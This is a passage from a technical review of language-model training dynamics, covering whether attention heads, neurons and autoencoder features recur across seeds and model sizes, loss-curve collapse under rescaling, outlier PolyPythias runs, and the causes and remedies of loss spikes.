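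The usual way to test what a head does is ablation, which means switching it off and measuring how much worse the model performs. Rivière and Trott switched off the two main disambiguation heads in the standard 14-million-parameter run by setting their query and key weights to zero. The model then distinguished word meanings less well than when they did the same to two other heads in that layer. One of the disambiguation heads mattered earlier in training and the other later. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablations on the nine extra seeds, so it remains unknown whether the heads in layer 4 have the same function as those in layer 3.

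Wang and colleagues' maps show how small changes to each head's weights affect predictions, so they are some evidence that heads serve the same function across seeds. In all four seeds, the heads of the induction circuit stood out from the others and had a distinctive relation to repeated phrases. However, this result comes from only four runs of one tiny model and may not generalize.

Xu has the best evidence that different runs can divide the same work among attention heads differently. Xu trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters six times on simple stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to repeat later. All six runs learned to do this. Xu identified candidate heads for this task by tracking how much their outputs varied from prompt to prompt. In one run, all four candidates were in the first layer. In the other five, the candidates were in the last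 three layers.

In the first of these runs, switching off the four first-layer heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. Switching off four other heads in that layer did not reduce accuracy, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers had little effect. In a second run, the four candidate heads were all in the last two layers, and switching them off cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

Xu then switched off the four first-layer heads in the second run that had the same numbers as the candidates in the first, and accuracy fell to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use these heads, but this doesn't follow, because head numbers are arbitrary across separate initializations. The four heads were in effect a random choice, and Xu reports no comparison with other first-layer heads in that run. The second run may depend on its first layer as a whole. The results still show that the last two layers are essential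 to the task in one run and nearly irrelevant in the other, but the detailed ablations cover only these two seeds.

A head's function can also change during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. Function-vector heads, which help a model work out a task from examples in its prompt, appeared at around step 16,000, and the paper argues that they develop from induction heads. Two runs with matching induction heads at step 2,000 could therefore differ later if different heads become function-vector heads. The study had only one run per model size, so it could not test this.

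### Neurons and other learned features

Individual neurons match less often than attention heads. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 seeds on 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across runs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons during training in five runs of the small Mistral GPT-2 model. They took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another run and subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other run's neurons together. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. More than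 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

The share depends heavily on the cutoff. At step 300,000, it was 11.33% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cutoff of 0.6. The first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, so the study cannot show whether these neurons form at the same time in different runs.

Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the universal neurons changed predictions far more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, this means the other 94% of neurons hardly matter, which is hard to believe. They may have switched off only a smaller sample of the others.

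Two runs can share a feature even if none of their neurons match, because a network can spread one feature over many neurons. Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. But the autoencoder has its own random seed, which affects the features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across autoencoder seeds, even though the language model was identical each time.

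*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that fail to recur individually still tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space, so they are not pure noise. It also reports that the recurring features carry most of the information that matters for prediction. Anyone who compares such features between two language models should therefore first train several autoencoders on one of them. If those autoencoders share only 30% of their features, a similar figure for two language models is no evidence that the models differ.

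### An experiment that could settle the question

The PolyPythias have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, when much of the change in these heads takes place. Researchers could fill these gaps by training the 160-million-parameter model from 30 new seeds, stopping each run at step 3,000, and saving a checkpoint every ten steps from step 200 on. The 30 runs would take 90,000 steps in total, fewer than the 143,000 of one complete run. Giving half of them a longer warm-up would help show whether heads form at the same time only because the runs share a learning-rate schedule.

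At each checkpoint, the researchers would score every head for previous-token attention and prefix matching, then match heads one-to-one between runs. They would then switch off each matched head and measure the loss on repeated text, using other heads from the same layer as a control. If matched heads formed within a few dozen steps of each other and removing them raised the loss by similar amounts in every seed, the common path would extend to internal structure. If the heads formed at the same time but their layers or the loss increases fell into distinct groups, the runs would share only the timing. Widely scattered formation times would be evidence against shared timing too. The same test for function-vector heads would need runs of well over 16,000 steps.

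## How the timing of stages changes with model size

Matching attention heads can form in models of different sizes as well as in runs with different seeds. In the Pythia family, several kinds of head appear after about the same number of tokens at every size studied. Other changes come earlier in larger models, and models of different sizes often behave most alike when their losses are equal. So whether size changes the timing of a stage depends partly on how early the stage occurs and partly on whether one measures time by tokens or by loss.

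### Circuits in the Pythia family

The best evidence for a shared timetable is in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested Pythia models on four simple tasks throughout training. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion. In the indirect-object task, a model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a coin to" and should prefer "Tom" to "Anna". The other tasks are choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

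To find a circuit, they estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the task. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. At each checkpoint, they scored the heads in the circuits for four known behaviours:

| Kind of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
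| Successor | Favours the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the correct name to the end of the sentence | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | Makes words that have already appeared less probable | Over a similar period, but at varying speeds |

Performance on the tasks improved as these heads appeared or soon afterwards. The smallest model never learned the indirect-object task. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Pythia's largest models use lower learning rates, which may have slowed them down.

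The attention heads used to solve the indirect-object task changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started moving names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over. The broad method stayed the same, and the larger models used a similar one. But their circuits had more components and included heads that detect repeated tokens, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked.

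Tigges and colleagues suggest that the timing is similar because every Pythia model trains on the same text and models learn frequent patterns first. Another possible explanation is batch size. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form depends only on batch size and context length, which are the same for every Pythia model, so it predicts that the heads will form at the same point in training regardless of model size.

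The formula makes a different prediction for OPT, a family of models from Meta trained with batches of 0.5 to 4 million tokens. With a context length of 2,048, it predicts that induction heads form after about 340 million tokens in the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters, and after 1.3 billion tokens in the 30-billion-parameter model. This extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit the formula. But if the formula is right, larger OPT models will seem to form these heads later even though size itself has no effect.

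### Three models with a billion active parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared one run each of three models from different families, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at up to ten checkpoints. If the number of tokens alone determined when heads form, all three models should form them after the same number of tokens. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

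Xu looked for induction heads and for heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text, often called attention sinks. Attending this way may let a head do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. To classify heads, Xu divided their attention to the relevant position by their attention to other positions. An induction head needed a ratio of at least 50, and a first-token head at least 30.

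| First checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 10% first-token heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% first-token heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

The difference in when induction heads form is less certain than it looks. OLMoE's earliest checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed at any time before that. OLMo ends training with only three induction heads and must form all three to reach the milestone, but it already has two by 10 billion tokens. If the milestone were two heads, Pythia and OLMo could have reached it at the same time, given the gaps between checkpoints.

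First-token heads are much better evidence that models of similar size can develop at different times. In Pythia, their share rose gradually from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion. In OLMo, it was still 7% at 117 billion tokens, then reached 70% by the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. Batch size cannot explain this difference, because both models process about 2.1 million tokens per step. The training text or details of the architecture may be responsible. The seed could also contribute, since there is only one run per model.

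### Heads that matter before their attention pattern forms

Attention patterns may also be misleading about when a head starts to matter. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested this in the same three models. Xu identified heads that attend to the first token at the end of training, then switched them off at earlier checkpoints. As controls, Xu used five random sets of the same number of heads.

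At 2 billion tokens, the OLMo heads paid no special attention to the first token. Their average ratio was 0.6, far below the threshold of 30. Yet switching them off lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than switching off the random sets. The corresponding heads in Pythia had a ratio of only 3.1 at 2 billion tokens and also mattered, although their effect on accuracy was smaller (1.9 standard deviations). They had not mattered at 0.5 billion. OLMo has no checkpoint before 2 billion tokens, so its heads may have become important earlier, and the two models agree only approximately.

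After 1 billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads had a strong attention pattern, with a ratio of 74, but switching them off slightly improved the model's predictions.

Xu concludes that the function of first-token heads can appear before their attention pattern. But the experiment shows only that these heads matter at 2 billion tokens, when they may be doing a different job. Xu's comparison of the three models gives a reason to suspect this, because three of Pythia's early induction heads later became first-token heads. Switching off these three reduced accuracy on an induction test by 10 percentage points when they first formed, but had no harmful effect at the end of training. Measuring which predictions get worse, and not just the overall fall in accuracy, could show whether the same thing explains the results at 2 billion tokens.

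### Comparing models at equal loss

The timing of some later changes depends on model size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) found that some mid-training transitions occur later in the two smallest Pythia models it studied than in larger ones. The ability to complete a repeated string of numbers also appeared earlier, on average, in the larger PolyPythias.

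Older work on OPT suggested that models of different sizes are better compared at equal loss than at equal numbers of training tokens. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They selected tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions got worse after the first 10% of training. Larger models also got worse on these tokens at first, but then improved. When they plotted these changes against perplexity on held-out text, the larger models' curves largely overlapped. They concluded that large models first repeat the behaviour of smaller ones and then go beyond it.

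Some of this overlap follows from the comparison itself. Models with equal perplexity on a broad sample of text have the same average loss on it, so their losses on large parts of that sample cannot all be very different. Accuracy on separate tasks is a stronger test. Xia and colleagues averaged it over 74 multiple-choice tasks, giving the models two solved examples before each question. They plotted the same results in four ways:

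| Accuracy plotted against | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | Curves for different sizes largely overlap |
| Training tokens | Larger models are ahead |
| Training steps | Larger models are ahead |
| Computation | Smaller models are ahead, except the 125-million-parameter one |

The same checkpoints can therefore show larger models reaching a stage earlier than smaller ones, later, or at the same time, depending on how training progress is measured. A larger model learns more from each token but needs more computation to process it. The largest OPT model uses about 1,400 times as much computation per token as the smallest. Measuring progress in training steps can favor larger models even more than measuring it in tokens, because their batches are often bigger. After 10,000 steps, the 30-billion-parameter model has processed 40 billion tokens and the smallest has processed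 5 billion.

Models with equal perplexity can still behave differently. Xia and colleagues generated text by choosing words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter one did. The results were often grammatical but implausible. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting this text, while larger ones improved at first and then got worse. Models with the same perplexity on ordinary text gave these passages different probabilities. The average over 74 tasks could also hide differences on individual tasks, and each size was trained only once.

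### Why early stages may line up when later ones do not

A simple formula for the loss could explain why the Pythia heads form together while some later transitions do not. Qiu and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, the average loss of their small transformers was close to

$$L(t,p) = L_0 + a\,t^{-\mu} + b\,p^{-\nu}$$

where $t$ is the number of training tokens, $p$ the number of parameters, and $L_0$ the estimated loss that no model can get below. The other symbols are positive constants. Under this formula, the gap between the losses of two sizes stays the same throughout training. Early on, loss falls so quickly that a smaller model needs few extra tokens to make up the gap. Later, it needs many more.

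Suppose the second term is $1.5\,t^{-0.3}$, with $t$ in billions of tokens, and a small model's loss is always 0.1 higher than a large one's. The small model needs 1.26 billion tokens to match the large model's loss at 1 billion, and about 280 billion to match its loss at 100 billion. A transition that happens at a particular loss would seem nearly simultaneous in the two models in the first case and much later in the small model in the second, especially on a chart with a logarithmic token axis.

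This explanation is plausible, but the numbers are invented, and Qiu and colleagues fitted the formula to models of generated images, leaving out the first billion tokens. It also doesn't explain why the largest Pythia models were slow to learn the indirect-object task. If that ability appeared at a fixed loss, the largest models should have been among the first to learn it.

### Supercollapse

Models of different sizes match most closely, at least in loss, when they are compared by the fraction of training completed. Qiu and colleagues use the term "supercollapse" for cases where the rescaled loss curves of different sizes lie closer together than the ordinary curves of different seeds.

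To choose how long to train each size, they first trained models at a constant learning rate with five seeds and found which combinations of size and training length gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. From these they estimated the best number of tokens, $t^*(p)$, as a power of the model's size. They then trained each size for that many tokens and rescaled its loss curve to end at exactly 1.

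The formula for the loss explains why the rest of the curves match too. For a fixed amount of computation, loss is lowest when

$$\mu\,a\,t^{-\mu} = \nu\,b\,p^{-\nu}$$

This means that, at the end of training, the part of the loss due to limited data and the part due to limited size have the same ratio, $r = \nu/\mu$, in every model. After a fraction $x$ of training, the rescaled loss is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}$$

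The number of parameters no longer appears in the formula for $\ell$, so all sizes have the same curve. This formula applies only to a constant learning rate. Other schedules change the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues argue that they change it in nearly the same way at every size.

The match can be closer than the spread between seeds because each run is divided by its own final value. Suppose that one seed's loss, after subtracting $L_0$, is 2% above average when training is 80% complete. It will probably still be above average at the end, say by 1.8%. Dividing one value by the other leaves a deviation of only about 0.2%. In general, if $\psi(t)$ is a run's relative deviation from the average, the deviation of its rescaled curve is roughly

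$$\psi(t) - \psi(t^*)$$

After rescaling, only random changes between $t$ and the end of training remain, whereas the ordinary spread between seeds includes all the noise accumulated up to $t$. Supercollapse does not let researchers predict a run's loss more precisely than the variation between seeds allows, because they need the run's final loss to rescale it.

Learning-rate decay makes the match closer because small updates add little noise late in training. Qiu and colleagues found that the typical deviation is proportional to

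$$\sqrt{\eta\,(1-\hat\tau)}$$

where $\eta$ is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak and $\hat\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates used so far, divided by the total for the whole run. When training is 80% complete, this gives 0.45 for a constant learning rate but 0.09 for one that falls steadily to zero. With a constant rate, the differences between sizes were about as large as those between seeds, so supercollapse appeared only with decay.

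### What breaks the collapse

The curves coincide only if researchers adjust the training settings properly as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for simple networks of every width, instead of scaling it with width, the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. Increasing the training length too quickly with model size had the same effect. The best number of tokens for their chess models grew as $p^{1.02}$, and raising the exponent to 1.2 was enough to separate the curves. Subtracting a poor estimate of $L_0$ also kept the curves from coinciding.

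Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to language models with between 300 million and 3.9 billion parameters. They found that three things must be the same at every size: the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and a quantity that describes how long past updates continue to influence the weights,

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\,\lambda\,D}$$

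Here $B$ is the batch size in tokens, $D$ the total number of training tokens, $\eta$ the peak learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, which controls how strongly the optimizer shrinks the weights at each step. In Meta's Llama 2 family, tokens per parameter and $\tau$ vary between sizes, and the curves do not coincide. Curves can match even when the number of tokens per parameter is not compute-optimal. Bergsma and colleagues obtained matching curves with as many as 234 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the usual estimate of the compute-optimal number.

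### Circuits behind matching loss curves

Models can share a loss curve without forming their circuits at the same point on it. Suppose that every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter and forms induction heads after 2 billion tokens, as most of the Pythia models did:

| Parameters | Tokens in the full run | Share of training completed when induction heads form |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 100% |
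| 1 billion | 20 billion | 10% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1% |

Induction heads would form at the very end of the smallest model's training and almost at the beginning of the largest model's. In practice, larger models often use larger batches, which should delay the heads. But by the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, the heads need only about 2.4 times as many tokens to form when the batch is four times as large, which is far too little to offset a training run ten or a hundred times as long.

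A sudden drop in loss when the heads form could make the rescaled curves differ, so a close enough match would be some evidence against such large differences in timing. But the drop could be hard to see, particularly near the start of training, when loss is falling quickly anyway. Bergsma and colleagues also smoothed their curves over 100 steps, which could hide a brief change. Neither they nor Qiu and colleagues compared the models' circuits.

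The rescaling also removes the differences in loss that Xia and colleagues found informative. Halfway through training, a small and a large model can both have a rescaled loss of 1.2 even though the large model predicts text much better. The large model will already have some abilities that the small one lacks if they depend on the actual loss.

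## Runs that depart from the common path

Runs develop alike only if training goes smoothly. Two of the 50 main PolyPythias runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, clearly departed from the rest. Much larger runs often have similar trouble, but their developers usually restart from an earlier checkpoint, so the finished model's history makes training look smoother than it was.

### Two outliers in fifty

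Van der Wal and colleagues searched for outliers using final accuracy on the four benchmarks where the models beat chance. A run counted as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds for that benchmark and model size. They report that only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters met this criterion. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, and their accuracy dropped suddenly during training.

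This rule works badly with only ten runs, because one extreme result inflates the standard deviation. Two of ten runs cannot both be more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same benchmark. Even if the other eight tie, the two can both be at most exactly two standard deviations below. Seed 4 averaged about −2.8 standard deviations across the four benchmarks and seed 3 only about −0.6, so it is hard to see how seed 3 met the threshold on any of them.

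A score based on medians avoids the problem:

$$z = \frac{x - \mathrm{median}(x)}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here MAD is the median distance from the median, and the constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. On this scale, seed 3 is about 9 units below the typical run and seed 4 about 31. These figures use scores from a regression that fits the real scores closely but may understate their spread. Seed 3 therefore seems to be an outlier, but a much milder one than seed 4.

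### The training map

To compare how the weights changed, van der Wal and colleagues drew training maps, a method that Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, developed. The method describes each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the weights, $z_t$, and fits a hidden Markov model to them. This model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states $s_t$, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each state $k$ has its own typical statistics:

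$$z_t \mid s_t = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size. An arrow on the map marks each change of state that occurs in at least one run.

The stable runs went through the states in a single line, from 0 to 4. Both outliers entered state 2 early and never reached state 3. They jumped to state 4 and then fell back to earlier states, which gives their map its forks. The changes in the weights at each transition, in standard deviations, were as follows:

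| Transition | Runs | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | Stable only | Median bias −0.44, size of weights −0.42, variance of weights −0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | Outliers only | Largest singular value +1.41, variance of biases +1.79, variance of singular values +1.71 |
| 4 to 0 | Outliers only | Evenness of weights +2.76, variance of biases −2.43, variance of singular values −2.99 |
| 4 to 1 | Outliers only | Evenness of weights +2.20, variance of singular values −2.21, largest singular value −1.94 |

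A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. In the outlier runs, these values first became more unequal. Then the differences between them collapsed, and accuracy fell sharply at the same time.

The outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell, which suggests that the weights might give an early warning. However, programs that assign these states usually choose the sequence that best explains the whole run, so an early checkpoint's label can depend on what happens later. If van der Wal and colleagues assigned states this way, the departure might not have been detectable when it happened.

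### When the transitions occur

Van der Wal and colleagues give the average step of each transition and its standard deviation across seeds. They exclude the two outliers from the figures for models with 410 million parameters.

| Parameters | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
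| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The paper's text puts the first transition near step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last near step 100,000. Only the last agrees with the table, which puts the middle two between steps 18,000 and 73,000.

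Up to 160 million parameters, runs of the same size change state at nearly the same steps regardless of seed. At 410 million, the largest size, even the eight stable runs change state tens of thousands of steps apart.

The close agreement at smaller sizes may be weak evidence of stages, because a hidden Markov model with five states has to divide training somewhere. Suppose that one statistic grows with the square root of the number of steps, without any sudden change, and that the states divide its range into five equal bands. The boundaries then fall after 4%, 16%, 36% and 64% of training, or at about steps 6,000, 23,000, 51,000 and 92,000. This is close to the timetable of the 70-million-parameter model. The actual hidden Markov model uses 14 statistics and its states need not cover equal bands, but it could still produce similar boundaries in any set of smooth runs.

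Hu and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They describe this training as smooth and insensitive to the seed, with the size of the weights rising steadily, but their method still divided it into several states, and all 40 runs went through them in the same order. The regular timing in the PolyPythias is therefore good evidence that weight statistics change reproducibly, but weak evidence that training has five real stages. One check would be to refit the maps with four or six states, which should move arbitrary boundaries but not real transitions. The forks are harder to dismiss, because a steady trend would not take a run back to an earlier state.

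### What the maps can predict

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether the maps predict final performance. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used a linear regression to predict the run's average score from these counts. At 410 million parameters, the regression explained 99% of the variance between seeds. At the smaller sizes, it explained between 3% and 75%, which is unimpressive. The five counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary freely, and with ten runs, four predictors unrelated to performance would explain 44% of the variance on average.

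The model fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs failed when used to assign states to the 410-million-parameter checkpoints, explaining only 18% of the variance in final scores. The models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs explained 96% or 97%.

These results are much less impressive than they look, because seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the variance and the eight stable runs have nearly equal scores. Giving seeds 3 and 4 their own scores and every other run the same average would explain roughly 98% of the variance. The maps separate the failed runs from the others, but the high percentages don't show that the maps can rank the stable runs. The regression also used the scores of the same ten runs it was meant to predict. Leaving out each run in turn and predicting it from the other nine would be a fairer test.

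Forecasting a run before it ends is harder still. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, so stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its compute. Hu and colleagues say that their regression, which relates the states to how soon a network learns its task, is not a forecast. The regression explained more than 90% of the variance where maps had forks, but under 10% for ordinary classifiers of photographs and handwritten digits, whose maps were linear.

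Their experiments also show that forks depend on the training recipe. When they removed the shortcut connections between layers and the normalization layers, which keep activations in a steady range, the CIFAR-100 map forked, and some runs took about twice as long to learn as others. In small networks that learn modular addition, adding normalization and changing other training settings removed the forks and made learning about 30 times faster. If the same holds for language models, a better recipe could have made seeds 3 and 4 ordinary runs.

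### Crashes in the Mistral runs

Stanford CRFM reports that training runs of its Mistral GPT-2 models crashed at different points, more often in the larger model, because numbers in the attention layers became too large for the 16-bit format. Adjusting the learning rate, the optimizer's settings and the weight decay didn't help. CRFM solved the problem by computing attention scores in 32 bits and dividing them by a factor that grows with the layer's depth.

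A run could finish training and still be flawed. Stanford CRFM suspected "structural flaws" in some of the finished models because a number that the software adjusts to avoid 16-bit errors had settled much lower in some runs than in others. Michaelov and colleagues later found an outlying checkpoint at step 256,000 of one of the larger models (seed 49). None of the run's other checkpoints in their analysis stood out, so an abnormal checkpoint does not always mean that the whole run is an outlier.

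The Pythia models were also trained in a 16-bit format, so a numerical fault could have caused the spikes in seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues describe how the weights changed in these runs but do not identify the cause.

### Spikes in models of up to 375 billion parameters

The most detailed recent account of loss spikes is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers score each step's loss with the median-based formula above, using recent steps for comparison. A spike begins when the score exceeds 5 and ends when it stays below 2 for three steps. They also count rollbacks, where they returned to a checkpoint before the latest one. (Names such as "36B" give approximate parameter counts.)

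| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches at every step, but the 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final run. Neither the data nor model size alone can explain this difference. With only one run per model, it is impossible to tell whether the 7B recipe is unstable or the extra spikes in that run were due to chance.

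In the first phase of the largest model's training, 69% of spikes occurred on branches that the developers later discarded. Anyone who studies only the final run will underestimate how often training goes wrong. Multi-seed suites that keep their failed runs, such as the PolyPythias, give a more accurate picture.

Scores can also fall without a loss spike. At one checkpoint of the 3.7B model, during a later stage of training, accuracy on a broad exam dropped by about 28 percentage points while the loss looked normal. Accuracy had recovered by the next evaluation. Researchers who compare runs at a single checkpoint could easily mistake such a dip for a difference between seeds.

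### What causes spikes

A loss spike can depend on the model's state as well as on the batch. Near step 199,540, the largest K2-Horizon model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers restarted several times from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached the same point spiked again. When they restarted from step 196,000 instead, the run passed that point without a spike. Presumably, small numerical differences grew over the extra 3,500 steps and changed the model's state.

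*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. When PaLM's developers replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, the spikes did not recur. In their own small models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off spikes only delayed the next ones.

The optimizer can bring a model into a vulnerable state. Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{v_k}$, where $v_k$ is a running average of squared gradients:

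$$v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_k^2$$

With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_k$ shrinks by about 0.1% per step while gradients are tiny, which doubles the effective step size after about 1,400 steps. Large steps can increase the loss where it curves sharply. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so the distance grows once $\eta h$ exceeds 2. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that the decay of $v_k$ preceded all seven loss spikes in a transformer with 10 million parameters, and that lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the spikes.

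Chen and colleagues studied a slower kind of failure, which they call a time bomb. A run looks healthy for most of training, then its loss rises and never recovers. They trace this to the scores that a model gives each possible next token. Adam tends to push all the scores in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. But between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format in their experiments can represent only even numbers. Scores of 3 and 4 make one token 2.7 times as probable as the other. If 300 is added to both, the computer rounds each to 304, and the tokens become equally probable.

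Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in 28-million-parameter models with five seeds. Models that stored and computed the output layer in 16 bits failed first, and those that stored it in 32 bits but computed in 16 failed later. Models that used 32 bits throughout that layer remained stable. This is strong evidence that rounding can cause such failures. But the researchers used unusually high learning rates to provoke them, so rounding may matter less in ordinary large runs.

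### Remedies and their limits

Developers usually respond to a severe loss spike by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and sometimes they also skip data. *ZClip* (2025) reports that PaLM's developers restarted more than 20 times and skipped several hundred batches each time. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the developers of Ling, a model with about 300 billion parameters, instead skip the affected update and return its data to the training mix later. If the spike continues, they lower the learning rate.

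Gradient clipping is meant to prevent spikes by shrinking gradients above a limit. A fixed limit did not prevent them in the largest K2-Horizon model, and *ZClip* proposes adjusting the limit during training. But warning signs are hard to find. In K2-Horizon, gradient size helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the rise in gradient size during those steps may already have been part of the spike.

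Changes to the model or optimizer can remove the cause. In five pairs of runs with matched seeds, Chen and colleagues greatly reduced brief spikes by adding adjustable scale factors to the normalization layers. The scale factors did not prevent time bombs, but three other methods did: penalising very large token scores, re-centring the output weights after every step, and training the output layer with a simpler optimizer than Adam.

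The learning-rate schedule may affect when spikes occur. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that most spikes in an earlier model from the same university came in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate was falling. In K2-Horizon, the 0.9B model also had a falling rate, and 91% of its spikes came that early. The other runs kept the rate constant, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came in that period. The developers suspect that the constant rate explains the difference.

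### Bad luck or a separate kind of failure

Seeds 3 and 4 could be extremes of the ordinary variation between seeds, or they could have failed in a distinct way that the other runs did not. The second explanation seems more likely because the eight stable runs had very similar scores, both outliers scored far below them, and no other run had loss spikes. Still, ten runs are too few to rule out intermediate cases, and the large gap between seeds 3 and 4 shows that the damage can vary.

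The seed may also matter less than the word "outlier" suggests. Suppose that every run has the same small probability $q$ of failing at each step. The share that survives $T$ steps is then

$$(1-q)^T \approx e^{-qT}$$

If 80% of runs stay stable for 143,000 steps and the failure rate is constant, only 64% would stay stable for twice as many. In that case, some of the stable runs would have become outliers with more training. The failure rate is a rough estimate because it comes from two failures in ten runs. Results from a family of chemistry models are consistent with a weakness in the training recipe. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that permanent jumps in loss occurred with several data-shuffling seeds. The jumps were more likely in deeper models and did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers.

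Brief spikes and permanent failures may also be less distinct than their names suggest. Half the spikes in the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run lasted four steps or fewer, but their peak scores had a median of 17 and a maximum of about 950. One mechanism could produce disturbances of every size, with only those above some threshold doing lasting damage.

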